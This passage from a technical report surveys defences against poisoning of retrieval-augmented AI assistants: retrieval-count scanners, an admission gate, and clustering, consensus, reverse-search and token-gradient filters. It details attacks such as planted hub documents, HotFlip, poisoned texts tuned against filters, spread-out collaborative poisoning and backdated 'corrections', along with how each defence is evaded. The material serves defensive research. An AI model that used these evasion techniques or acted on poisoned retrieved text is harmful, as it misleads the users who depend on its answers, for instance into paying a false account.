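| MS-COCO (images) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FiQA (financial texts) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| CodeSearchNet (program code) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The average falls from 1.00 to 0.82, almost entirely because of the three collections of text and code. According to the paper, the average falls because the poisoned items shift the baseline against which the scanner compares each document. Another reason is that the number of places in the lists is fixed. If a fraction *f* of the documents is poisoned and takes every place in every list, each poisoned document gets on average 1/*f* times as many hits as the average document. At 2% that is 50 times the average, but at 30% it is only 3.3 times, which many natural hubs exceed.

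An attacker who floods the index therefore makes each planted document harder to pick out, though the flood itself should be easy to notice. In the invented assistant, 30% of the index would be 30,000 chunks, as many as are normally new or edited in 15 weeks. Even 2% would be 2,000 chunks, a week's worth. At 2%, reviewers with an alert budget of 0.2% would look at 200 chunks and see at most a tenth of the poison, even with an AUC of 1.00.

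To estimate the number of false alarms, Habler and colleagues ran the scanner on one million web passages from MS MARCO, where they had planted nothing. A budget of 0.1% would give reviewers 1,000 passages to check, none of which scored as high as 10. The 99th-percentile score was 2.3, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13–17. From these results, the researchers derive a "5.8×" separation between hubs and clean data and suggest investigating any document that scores above 10.

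But the hub scores came from collections of about 5,000 items, and the clean scores from a collection 200 times as large. A scan with 10,000 queries and 20 results each produces 200,000 hits, an average of 40 per item in the small collections but only 0.2 per passage in the large one, where most passages would have had no hits. The z-scores come from different distributions, so the ratio between them doesn't show how far a hub would stand out among a million passages. Measuring that would require planting hubs in the large collection and repeating the scan.

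### Scoring a document before it becomes searchable

A scan finds a hub only after the search has been able to return it, perhaps for days. Pathak and Sharma move the count forward to the moment when a document arrives. Their gate uses a fixed set of *M* sentinel queries $q_1,\dots,q_M$. For each one it stores a threshold $\tau_j$, which is the relevance score of the k-th best document now in the index. A new document *d* would enter the top-k for that query only if it scored higher than $\tau_j$. The gate calculates the fraction of sentinel queries for which this would happen:

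$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\langle d,q_j\rangle>\tau_j\right]$$

Here $\langle d,q_j\rangle$ is the cosine similarity (all embeddings have length 1), and the bold 1 is one if the bracketed condition is true and zero otherwise. In the toy index with three results, the third-best chunk for the question about a cancelled trip scored 0.86. The edited parking page scored 0.94, so it would count as a hit for that query. If *h(d)* is above a limit θ, the gate holds the document for review.

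The gate keeps a short list of the best scores for each sentinel query and updates it when documents are added or removed, so it doesn't need to search the whole index again for each new document. Scoring a document and updating the lists took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add it, or about 3%. Edits have to go through the gate too, because otherwise an attacker could get a harmless page admitted and then rewrite it.

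Pathak and Sharma tested the gate on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents with 5,571 sentinel queries and ten results per query. They set θ so that it would hold back 1% of a separate random sample of 5,000 ordinary documents, which gave a limit of 0.0007. That is a very small number of hits:

$$0.0007\times5{,}571\approx3.9\qquad\text{against an average of}\qquad\frac{10\times5{,}571}{100{,}000}\approx0.56$$

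The gate therefore holds back a document that would be retrieved for about four or more sentinel queries, compared with an average of 0.6 per document. If hits fell at random, about 0.3% of documents would reach four. In the experiment, 1.2% of randomly chosen documents reached four, because real hits are spread far less evenly than random ones.

The invented assistant has the same number of chunks and results, so it could use the same limit. That limit, a retrieval rate of 0.07%, equals 3.5 appearances a day. The poisoned travel page appears 180 times a day, about 50 times the limit. A chunk of the memo on paying one vendor appears once a day, which is below the limit.

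### The price of staying quiet

An attacker who knows about the gate can try to stay below the limit. Pathak and Sharma simulated this with hubs designed to appear for questions on one topic and no others. A parameter λ set the strength of the penalty for appearing elsewhere. The sentinel queries differed from the attacker's questions, so the gate couldn't succeed just by testing the questions under attack.

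| Penalty λ | Share of the topic's questions reached | Share of sentinel queries reached | Hubs held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | under 0.05% | 35.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the hubs appeared for fewer sentinel queries, they also reached fewer of the questions they targeted. At λ = 4, a hub appeared for about 61 of the 5,571 sentinel queries, still well above the limit of four, and reached only a quarter of its topic's questions. Pathak and Sharma count a hub as effective if it reaches at least 20% of the topic, and the gate held back at least 92.5% of effective hubs at every setting. That threshold is their choice, however. At λ = 8, a hub reached 7% of the topic's questions, which may be enough for an attacker who needs to mislead only one employee, and about two thirds of these hubs got past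 the gate.

The hubs in the table are vectors, which the researchers could place anywhere. For a more realistic attack, they used HotFlip, a method that swaps tokens in a text to bring its embedding closer to a chosen point. The resulting texts were 32 tokens long and didn't read as normal sentences. Over five runs with different random seeds, the gate held back an average of 91% of them (range 79% to 100%). This is good evidence that the gate works against crude text attacks, but it doesn't show how well the gate would work against a hub written in fluent prose. Such a hub might be weaker, but it would be more likely to get past a human reader.

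### False alarms on the most used documents

Any popular document behaves much like a planted hub. Pathak and Sharma treated the 1% of documents retrieved most often in their corpus (1,000 documents) as natural hubs and scored each as if it were new. The gate held back 86% of them, and 94% on a second corpus of general web and encyclopedia text.

The gate holds back 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that people's questions retrieve most, but the overall rate of false alarms doesn't show this. A random sample of 2,000 documents should contain about 20 natural hubs, of which the gate would hold back about 17. It held back 24 documents from the sample in total, so natural hubs probably accounted for roughly 70% of the false alarms.

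The same caution applies to another result. Pathak and Sharma also tested 1,500 definitions and overviews, general texts that one might expect to be hub-like, and the gate held back only 1.1% of them. But they had first removed any passage that was among the natural hubs, so the result shows that a text doesn't become a hub just by being general, not that a company's most popular overview would pass the gate.

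Suppose people edit the invented assistant's most retrieved chunks as often as any others. Of the 2,000 chunks added or edited in a week, 20 would then be natural hubs, and the gate would hold back about 17 of them. While the new version of the glossary waits for approval, a thousand queries a day would get the old version or none.

Raising the limit to 0.003 would have released nearly all the natural hubs in this corpus, since half scored no more than 0.0011 (about six sentinel queries) and 99% scored no more than 0.0029 (about 16). The gate should still have held back most topic hubs that scored around 0.066, the average at λ = 2, but it would have missed more of those with lower scores. The invented glossary, with a retrieval rate of 20%, would still be far above the limit.

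If the glossary and a planted page are retrieved equally often, no threshold on the count can flag one and clear the other, so somebody has to look at the text or where it came from. In a Cisco blog post on the scanner, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning any flagged document for malicious content. A company can also read its natural hubs once, record the approved versions, and afterwards review only what has changed. This works because natural hubs are relatively few and people tend to know them. Quarantining every popular page until someone has read it would make the assistant worse at the questions people ask most.

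### Whether to count topic by topic

A hub on one topic can have a modest retrieval count across the whole system, so it seems sensible to count separately for each topic. Habler and colleagues put 10 hostile topic hubs into a collection with 15 harmless hubs that appeared for queries of every kind, and limited the scanner to 10 alerts. All 10 alerts were for harmless hubs, but when the scanner used only queries from the targeted topic, it found all the hostile ones.

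Pathak and Sharma compared their gate with a version that calculated a robust z-score within each topic and took the highest. In the main comparison, counting by topic caught no additional effective hubs with any of five embedding models. When they repeated the comparison with five random seeds, the gain averaged 1.8 percentage points and reached 6.5, which doesn't quite match the main result. Against the HotFlip texts, counting by topic lowered average recall from 91% to 85%.

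The researchers attribute this to the geometry of the embeddings. Embeddings of queries on different topics share a common direction. With the study's main embedding model, the average query embedding for a topic had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the average for all queries. A document at the centre of one topic is therefore also fairly close to the overall average, so it will be retrieved for some queries on other topics. The researchers searched directly for a vector that would be retrieved often for one topic and rarely for others, but didn't find one.

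The two results are compatible because the systems raise alarms differently. Cisco's scanner ranks documents and passes on the top ten, so it misses a topic hub whenever ten other documents rank higher. The test guaranteed this by including 15 such documents. The hostile hubs still ranked high. Their AUC was 0.995, so if this collection also had about 5,000 items, only about 25 others ranked above the average hostile hub. A somewhat larger alert budget should have caught many of them. Pathak and Sharma's gate holds back every document above a fixed limit, however many others rank higher. When they ran Cisco's scanner on their own data, where the smallest alert budget was 400 documents, it found every hub with or without separate topics.

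For the invented assistant, counting retrievals over all queries is enough to find the poisoned travel page, provided that reviewers check past the glossary and the other familiar hubs. If they can check only ten documents a day and the same ten natural hubs top the list every time, they should either exclude approved documents or scan by topic.

Pathak and Sharma report an exception for small, isolated topics. One of their collections, TREC-COVID, had only 50 queries about a subject far from the others. There, an effective hub could be retrieved rarely overall and get past both versions of the gate, and the version that counted by topic did worse. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that employees ask the assistant ten questions a day about patents, and the index has 40 chunks on the subject. A planted page that appears for three of those questions reaches 30% of the topic, but its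 overall rate is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, just below the limit. Counting within the topic doesn't help much, because ten questions with ten results each fill 100 places. If the 40 chunks share them, each appears for 2.5 questions on average, so a planted page that appears for three isn't unusual.

An attacker can also spread the hits over many documents, so that no single document has to be retrieved often. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) presents an attack that uses groups of related documents to target a whole topic. It tests the attack against two counts in an index of two million Wikipedia documents: a sampled k-occurrence, and the number of links that lead to each document in the index's internal graph. With limits calibrated on harmless documents, both counts detected 0% of the poisoned documents.

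### Attacks on a single question

Retrieval counts are practically useless against an attacker who targets only one question. Five poisoned texts written for a single question, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, are unlikely to be retrieved for any other. If that question isn't among the 5,571 sentinel queries, each text will probably score zero. If it is, each scores 1/5,571, or about 0.0002, which is below a limit of 0.0007. Pathak and Sharma exclude such attacks from the scope of their gate, and Habler and colleagues list attacks with low retrieval rates among the limitations of their scanner.

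More sentinel queries would cover more questions, but an attack on a covered question can still go undetected. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) considers an attacker who adds many documents, each of which appears for too few sentinel queries to cause an alarm, but which together take over the results for one target query. A defender could look for groups of similar documents that arrive together, but the attacker can then adjust the group until its embeddings look just like those of a legitimate bulk upload. In the invented assistant, ten new pages about Norvik's bank account would produce the same retrieval counts whether they came from an attacker or from the finance department uploading its folder on the supplier.

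## Signs of poisoning within a single list of results

Poisoned documents that target a single question rarely stand out in counts across queries, but they may look odd next to the other results for that question. Several research groups have built filters that check search results and remove suspicious ones before the model reads them. A monitor can run the same checks on logged results to flag searches for human review.

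### Three near-identical results

Suppose an employee asks for the account number to pay the supplier Norvik, and the search returns five results. Three of them are short notes that give the same new account number in slightly different words. Another employee asks about annual leave and gets versions of the leave policy from three different years.

| Place | Norvik's bank account | Annual leave |
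| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Note on the new account | Leave policy 2026 |
| 2 | Second note on the new account | Leave policy 2025 |
| 3 | Third note on the new account | Leave policy 2024 |
| 4 | Supplier record | Leave FAQ |
| 5 | Guide to paying invoices | Public holidays |

In both lists, the top three results have a cosine similarity of 0.94 with each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.72. Each group of three has a context share of 3/5, or 60%. Both measures are therefore the same whether the three results are poisoned documents or old policies that a company has kept.

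The texts differ in that the three notes agree on the account number, while the policies may disagree on the number of days. The similarities don't reflect this difference because changing one number on a long page barely changes its embedding.

Comparing the results with each other takes little compute. Ten results form 45 pairs, so the hypothetical assistant would need 225,000 comparisons a day, and the index already holds the embeddings. Deciding how similar two results must be to count as suspicious is harder.

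### Removing the tightest group

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how close poisoned documents lie to each other in 900 cases, using 100 questions from each of three datasets under each of three attacks. Two attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG, and the third, POISONCRAFT, adds an optimised string of tokens to a fixed template. In 896 cases, the poisoned documents were closer on average to each other than to the benign ones. In 862 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned documents into one group.

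For PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever, the average distance on Natural Questions was 0.38 between poisoned documents, 0.68 between benign ones and 0.72 between the two kinds. If embeddings have length 1, a distance *d* corresponds to a cosine of 1 − *d*²/2, so the cosines are about 0.93, 0.77 and 0.74. The pattern was weakest on MS MARCO when the attacker optimised the texts against the retriever. In that case, the distances were 0.52 between poisoned documents and 0.63 between poisoned and benign ones, and all the poisoned documents fell into one group for only 82% of the questions.

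The GuardRAG filter fetches ten results instead of the usual five. It drops near-copies, which it defines as results with a cosine of at least 0.98 with a higher-ranked one. For each remaining result it then finds the distance to the nearest other result, sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap. One of the paper's cases is a question about an award that the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel won in 1992. Five poisoned passages named the wrong award, and the sorted distances were:

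$$0.32,\ 0.32,\ 0.32,\ 0.34,\ 0.36\quad\big|\quad 0.61,\ 0.61,\ 0.74,\ 0.80,\ 0.95$$

The midpoint of the gap, 0.49, becomes the threshold for this list. The algorithm merges the closest documents into groups until the average distance between groups exceeds the threshold. Here the five poisoned passages formed one group and the other five results stayed separate. GuardRAG gives each group *C* of three or more documents a score:

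$$S(C)=\cos(q,\mu_C)\cdot\log(|C|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_C}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the centre of the group and $\sigma_C$ is the average distance of its documents from that centre. A group scores highly if it is large, tight and close to the question. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and passes the rest to the model.

The extra results matter because poisoned texts can fill nearly all of a list of five, as they did in the PoisonedRAG experiments. That leaves almost nothing to compare them with and almost nothing to answer from once they are gone. Jiao and colleagues tested the effect on HotpotQA with three poisoned documents and Llama 2 13B, an older open model:

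| Results fetched | Clustering filter | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | No | 76% | 22% |
| 10 | No | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | Yes | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | Yes | 3% | 86% |

Most of the protection against the attack came from clustering, while the extra results mainly helped the model answer correctly afterwards. An attacker could respond by adding ten texts instead of five to fill the longer list. The experiments had at most five poisoned documents among the ten results, so they don't show how well GuardRAG would work against this.

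With five poisoned documents per question, GuardRAG cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 77–87% to 2–8% with Llama 2 13B, and from 23–40% to 0–8% with GPT-4o. It makes no extra calls to a language model, but queries took 7.7 seconds on average on two consumer graphics cards. That is a long wait for an employee who needs an answer, but it wouldn't matter for a monitor that checks logs overnight.

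### When honest documents agree

GuardRAG also has an upper limit of 0.70 on the threshold. If the midpoint of the gap is higher, GuardRAG skips clustering, because benign documents would start to merge. The limit doesn't always prevent such merging, since the average distance between benign documents in the 900 cases was only 0.65–0.68, depending on the dataset.

The paper describes one such failure, on a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. The threshold was 0.697, just under the limit, and nine of the ten results formed a single group. GuardRAG removed five poisoned passages along with the four that gave the right county, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but a model can't do that for questions about a company's internal files.

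Jiao and colleagues also ran the filter on lists with no poisoned documents. With the filter, 90% of answers were correct on ordinary lists, and adding near-copies of correct passages did not change that figure. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72%, and the filter removed 36% of the legitimate results.

The filter would also remove all three leave policies, including the current one. Their cosine similarity of 0.94 is too low for the near-copy rule and corresponds to a distance of 0.35, while the other two results are 0.75 from their nearest neighbour. The threshold would be 0.55, so all three policies would fall below it.

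### Trusting the majority

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach. They assume that poisoned documents make up fewer than half of the results, and remove the documents that differ from the majority.

RAGSentinel uses a separate open model, by default the embedding model BGE-M3, to examine the results. This model first reads the question alone and then the question with each result in turn, and the filter records how much each result changes the model's internal state. Part of the change comes from the topic, which all the results share, so RAGSentinel subtracts the average change. It then finds the geometric median of what is left, the point with the smallest total distance to all the results:

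$$c=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert$$

Here $z_i$ is the remaining change for result *i*. In one dimension, the median used here is the ordinary median. If five results had the values 1, 2, 3, 90 and 90, it would be 3, which is close to the majority. The filter scores each result by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours. It passes on only the lowest-scoring results, at most half of the total.

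Most of the tests had one poisoned document among ten results. With Mistral 7B as the answering model, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. Across three attacks, the filter missed 5–10% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1–6% of the benign ones. It added about half a second per query.

Without an attack, the filter lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by zero to five percentage points. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 7 points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS MARCO. Quan and colleagues call the loss negligible, which is roughly true only for Mistral. The losses may occur because the filter discards at least half of every list, whether or not the list contains poison.

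### The majority problem

If one more poisoned result replaced the 1 in the example above, the values would be 2, 3, 90, 90 and 90, and the median would rise from 3 to 90. A consensus filter would then keep the poisoned results and discard the clean ones.

RAGSentinel's performance declines well before poison reaches half of the list. Quan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poisoned documents can move the median from the centre of the benign ones. If *k′* of the *k* results are poisoned, and no two benign results are further apart than Δ, the distance is at most

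$$\frac{k}{k-2k'}\,\Delta$$

The denominator shrinks as *k′* grows and reaches zero when half the results are poisoned. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, averaged over the three datasets, rises along with the limit:

| Poisoned results out of 10 | Largest possible shift of the median | Attacker's answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 Δ | 6% |
| 2 | 1.67 Δ | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5 Δ | 22% |
| 4 | 5 Δ | 36% |

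With five poisoned results there is no limit at all, and accuracy on Natural Questions dropped to 31%.

GuardRAG removes a large, tight group and RAGSentinel keeps one, so they fail on different lists. Applied in their simplest form to invented lists of five results, the two rules would do the following:

| List | Remove the tightest large group | Keep the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three poisoned notes, two honest pages | Removes the poison | Keeps the poison |
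| Three versions of an honest policy, two other pages | Removes the policy | Keeps the policy |
| One poisoned page, four similar honest pages | Removes the honest pages | Removes the poison |

No rule based only on the similarities can classify both of the first two lists correctly, because their similarities are the same. A filter still has to decide whether to remove documents before the model can answer. A monitor can instead report that one group of very similar documents makes up most of the list, so that a person can check who wrote them and when.

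Agreement is also different from truth, or even relevance. In one of RAGSentinel's case studies, the question was at what age Americans can withdraw money from a retirement account. Two poisoned passages had distances of 1.84 and 2.44 from the consensus. Two harmless pages that only listed common questions had 1.92 and 1.95, so both looked more suspicious than one of the poisoned passages. In another case, about which television network had broadcast an episode of a sitcom, the document closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love. (The published formula can't give a distance above 2, so the case studies must use a different scale from the one in the paper.)

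Looking for results that differ from the majority is a problem when a company has written little about the question. If Norvik's account number appears on one genuine page and the other results are general guides to invoices, the genuine page may differ from the majority as much as a poisoned one does.

### Searching again from each result

Flagging any document that lies unusually close to the question is simpler, but it would not single out the edited parking page in the toy index from the start. The travel policy and the expenses FAQ both scored higher than that page, so any limit low enough to catch it would also remove the two best answers.

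*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines closeness to the question with a second search. Its filter fetches 20 results, uses each one as a query and compares the new list with the original. A document very close to the question has nearly the same neighbours as the question, in nearly the same order. An ordinary relevant document also has neighbours that have little to do with the question, so its list should differ more.

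To compare two lists, BiRD takes the *n* documents that appear in both and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of document *j*:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

ρ is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The filter divides the document's relevance score by 1 − ρ and removes the document if the quotient is above 2.5. In an invented example, the original search ranks five shared documents 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and two results each have a relevance score of 0.8.

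| Result used as a query | Ranks of the five shared documents | ρ | 0.8/(1 − ρ) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned page | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.9 | 8.0 | Remove |
| Ordinary page | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | Keep |

Gao and colleagues tested each half of the score separately, with five poisoned documents per question, the retriever Contriever and Qwen2.5 7B as the answering model. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer:

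| Filter | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 85% | 89% |
| Closeness to the question only | 34% | 41% | 53% |
| Reverse search only | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| Both | 24% | 24% | 16% |

Closeness was informative, but on MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a filter that used it alone let through two to three times as many successful attacks as one that used the combined score. Each filter had one fixed threshold, so better thresholds might narrow the gap.

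The combined filter also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 66% to 57% on HotpotQA, from 81% to 60% on MS MARCO and from 77% to 62% on Natural Questions. Legitimate pages that closely resemble the question may account for some of this loss. For example, an FAQ entry that opens with the user's exact question would, like a poisoned document, have nearly the same neighbours as the question.

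BiRD also did little against prompt injection, in which the planted text contains instructions for the model. In the same set-up, these attacks succeeded 25–36% of the time with BiRD and 26–32% without it.

The filter added an average of 0.9 seconds per query. Running a second search from each of ten results would add 50,000 searches a day for the invented assistant. Gao and colleagues suggest calculating the similarities between documents in advance, which works well for a stable collection but requires updating the similarities whenever somebody adds or edits a page.

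### Words written for the search engine

The methods above compare a document with its neighbours. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead searched each document for words that seem to be there only to raise its relevance score. They had found that poisoned and relevant documents both lie close to the question, and warned that a filter based on embeddings alone could confuse the two.

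GMTP calculates a gradient for every token (a word or part of a word). The gradient measures how strongly a small change to that token would affect the relevance score. The filter takes up to ten tokens with the largest gradients, hides each in turn, and has BERT, a small language model, predict the hidden token from the surrounding text. It then averages the five lowest probabilities that BERT assigned to the hidden tokens.

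A normal word is often predictable from its sentence, but a token inserted to influence the search engine usually isn't. GMTP therefore averages the predicted probabilities of tokens in a document, and removes the document if this average is below a tenth of the typical value for relevant documents in that collection. On Natural Questions, the average was about 30% for relevant documents and at most 0.03% for poisoned ones.

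With DPR, a widely used retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents in tests of three attacks on three datasets. One of the attacks, Adversarial Decoding, uses a language model to choose optimised words that also sound natural. GMTP caught all of these documents, while a standard filter, which measures how predictable the whole text is, caught only 21–62%. When there was no attack, GMTP lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points.

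Because GMTP judges each document separately, it can catch a single poisoned document and doesn't depend on most of the results being clean. But every poisoned document in these tests contained words optimised for retrieval. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss false information in naturally written text, which they didn't test. GMTP would probably let through many of the plain false passages that succeeded in the PoisonedRAG experiments, since those passages contained no optimised words. It also needs the retriever's gradients, which a company that buys its embeddings from an online service normally doesn't receive.

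Another defence, D-SCAN, checks whether the attention of the model that writes the answer collapses onto a few documents. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely offer. Concentrated attention can also be harmless. If only one of ten results gives the account number, a good model's attention should concentrate on that result.

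### Filters as alarms

A filter that sometimes removes a benign document reduces accuracy somewhat, but an alarm that is wrong as often would overwhelm the people who review it. On lists without poison, GuardRAG's clustering removed an average of 0.8 documents per question. Each removed group has at least three documents, so it removed a group for at most 27% of the questions. At that rate, the invented assistant's 5,000 daily queries would set off up to 1,300 false alarms. If RAGSentinel wrongly flagged 1–6% of all benign results, as it did in the tests with one poisoned document, it would flag 500–3,000 of the 50,000 results retrieved each day.

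Many of these alarms would repeat. The three leave policies form the same group every time somebody asks about leave, so a reviewer could approve the group once, as with natural hubs. The company could also limit alarms to subjects where a wrong answer is expensive, such as payment details. An unfamiliar group of three notes about a supplier's bank account is worth a few minutes of review, even if most such groups are harmless.

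### Attacks that leave no tight group

An attacker who knows that a filter looks for groups can add just one document. GuardRAG considers only groups of three or more, so its group check can't remove that document, and it may remove honest documents that agree with each other. If the attacker added five exact copies of a poisoned text, the rule against near-copies would delete four and leave the fifth in the context.

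A consensus filter is better suited to catching a single poisoned document, since one document in ten can hardly move the median. But RAGSentinel's tests didn't include CorruptRAG, whose single poisoned document also mentions the correct answer and might therefore look more like the clean results.

Jiao and colleagues tried two ways of spreading out five poisoned documents. In the milder test, they wrote the documents as two groups of three and two, and GuardRAG removed 99% of them. GuardRAG removes only one group per list, so it could have removed at most three of the five documents, or 60%, if the groups had really been separate. The texts must nearly always have remained close enough to merge into one group, so the test doesn't show how well GuardRAG handles separate groups.

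In the harder test, the attacker wrote 15 candidate texts and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that were hardest to group. The filter then removed only 72% of the poisoned documents, and the attack succeeded on 23% of the questions, up from 6% in the milder test. Spreading out the texts did not weaken the attack when there was no defence. It succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for the two groups.

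Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how their filter worked. Each attacker wrote 50 texts, ran them through a copy of the filter and submitted the one most likely to pass. The attacks succeeded on 3–11% of questions, a rate little higher than the ordinary attack's. The attackers weren't supposed to know which model the filter used, but the model they used in their copy, BGE-M3, was also the filter's default. Their copy was therefore probably better than a real attacker's would be. However, picking the best of 50 finished texts is a weaker attack than rewriting one text until it passes.

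Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, an attack from September 2026 tested in 108 configurations, spreads one false claim over five mild documents. Checks on individual documents become less useful because no single document has to make the whole claim. The five documents also don't have to repeat each other, so they can be less similar than five paraphrases would be. To find them, a reviewer would have to read the results together and notice what they jointly imply.

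CamoDocs mixes benign text into the poisoned documents. An embedding represents a whole chunk, so the more benign text a chunk contains, the more its embedding resembles those of clean chunks. The added text may also make the chunk a poorer match for the question, which limits how much an attacker can use. But on a subject with only one or two genuine pages, even a chunk with a lot of benign text can reach the top ten results. A false account number in an otherwise accurate page about a supplier would hardly change the distance between that page's embedding and those of the other results.

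## New and recently edited documents

Every poisoned document is new to the index at some point, whether the attacker adds a page or rewrites an old one. Even an edit that barely changes a page's embedding creates a new version with a new edit time. But every honest document is also new at some point, and people add or edit 2,000 chunks a week in the invented assistant. Newness can therefore narrow a search for poison, but it can't show which documents are poisoned.

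### Why newness helps an attacker

When two company pages disagree, the newer one is usually right, because prices, policies and account numbers change. A recent date can therefore lead people and language models to favor a false page over an accurate older one. A new page has also had fewer readers who might have corrected it.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether language models favour passages with recent dates when reranking search results. They used seven models and 129 queries from two standard search collections. For each query, the model first reranked the top 100 passages from a keyword search. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and had the model rerank the list again. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to 1 January 1926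 for the passage in first place. A model that ranked passages only by date, newest first, would have reversed the list and raised the average year of the top ten by 90.

The actual increase was 0.8–4.8 years. Neighbouring passages were one year apart, so an increase of 4.8 years means the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked an average of 4.8 places lower than those in the old top ten. Some individual passages moved by as many as 95 places.

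In a second experiment, four open models compared pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. A date in 1980 was then added to the passage the model had preferred, and a date in 2025 to the other. The last column of the table shows how often the model switched its preference to the other passage.

| Model | Increase in the top ten's average year (two collections) | Average places moved | Preferences reversed |
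| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 and 4.8 | 5.0 and 5.3 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 and 2.2 | 2.6 and 2.4 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 and 2.8 | 3.5 and 3.7 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.8 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 and 1.4 | 1.8 and 2.0 | not tested |

These figures probably overstate the influence of dates. The first ranking put the oldest dates at the top by design, so reshuffling for any reason would raise the average year of the top ten. The pairs have the same problem, because the test could register only moves away from the older passage. A run with the same date on every passage would have shown how much of the movement came from the dates, but the experiments compared only undated and dated lists. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, and within each family the larger one was generally steadier. The study makes a preference for recent text plausible and shows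 that a date in plain text can coincide with large moves, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a current reranker.

An attacker can also present the false answer as newer information. CorruptRAG describes the correct answer as out of date, and MONOLOGUE, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in October 2026, presents the false answer as a correction to the record, with a date attached. In their comparison of one-document attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of the targets from Natural Questions, 82% from HotpotQA and 40% from MS MARCO.

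On MS MARCO, MONOLOGUE did worse than CorruptRAG-AK, which reached 60%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since CorruptRAG-AK alone succeeded on 33 targets and MONOLOGUE alone on 13. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the dataset's keyword-heavy queries suit CorruptRAG-AK better. But the search returned MONOLOGUE's document for 99% of these queries, so nearly all of its failures happened after retrieval. A dated correction is evidently persuasive only in some settings.

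ASTUTE, which weighs the retrieved text against what the model learned in training, was the most effective of the three defences in the main comparison. It cut MONOLOGUE's success rate to 30%, 46% and 21%. A company can't expect the same protection for its internal facts, such as Norvik's account number, because no model learned them in training.

Zhao and colleagues put 100 poisoned documents into the index at once and asked 100 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted. The search returned none of the poisoned documents, which gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3.7%. This is the most important result for a monitor, because retrieval counts and checks for groups of similar results tend to miss documents that rarely appear for untargeted questions. The monitor can still see from the log that somebody added the text recently.

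### Three different times

"Recently" can refer to three times, and an attacker has a different degree of control over each:

- the claimed date, which is whatever the text gives as its date of publication or revision;
- the edit time, which the source reports for the latest change;
- the indexing time, at which the company's own software first made this version searchable.

Anyone who can write a document's text can choose its claimed date. The edit time is more reliable on a wiki whose server records it, because an ordinary editor can't alter the server's history. But an uploaded file's edit time may come from the author's computer, and an outside website's edit time is whatever the site's operator reports. Even an accurate edit time may not mean that the substance changed. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which most updates to web pages were minor but still reset the "last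 updated" date.

Only the indexing time is fully the defender's own record. Unfortunately, the claimed date is the one that influences the model, as it was the only thing that Fang and colleagues changed. A monitor should therefore take its measure of newness from the indexing time and use the other two for comparison. In the invented assistant, three pages might have these times:

| Page | Claimed date | Edit time | Indexing time | Possible explanation |
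| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave policy | 2 March | 2 March | 3 March | Ordinary update |
| Norvik payment note | 5 January | 3 March | 4 March | Late upload, or a backdated text |
| Supplier's price list | 1 March | 12 June last year | 4 March | Unreliable clock, or a forged edit time |

None of these mismatches proves anything, and companies create many of them when they import old files. But if someone uses a note dated January to explain a February payment, it matters that the note first appeared in the index in March.

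When the company switches to a new embedding model, the software may re-index all 100,000 chunks in one night, which would make them all look new. To avoid this, the operator can store a hash of each chunk's text, a short code computed from the text that changes when the text does. If the hash is unchanged, the chunk keeps its original indexing time. Fixing a comma will still change the hash, so it helps to store the size of the change as well.

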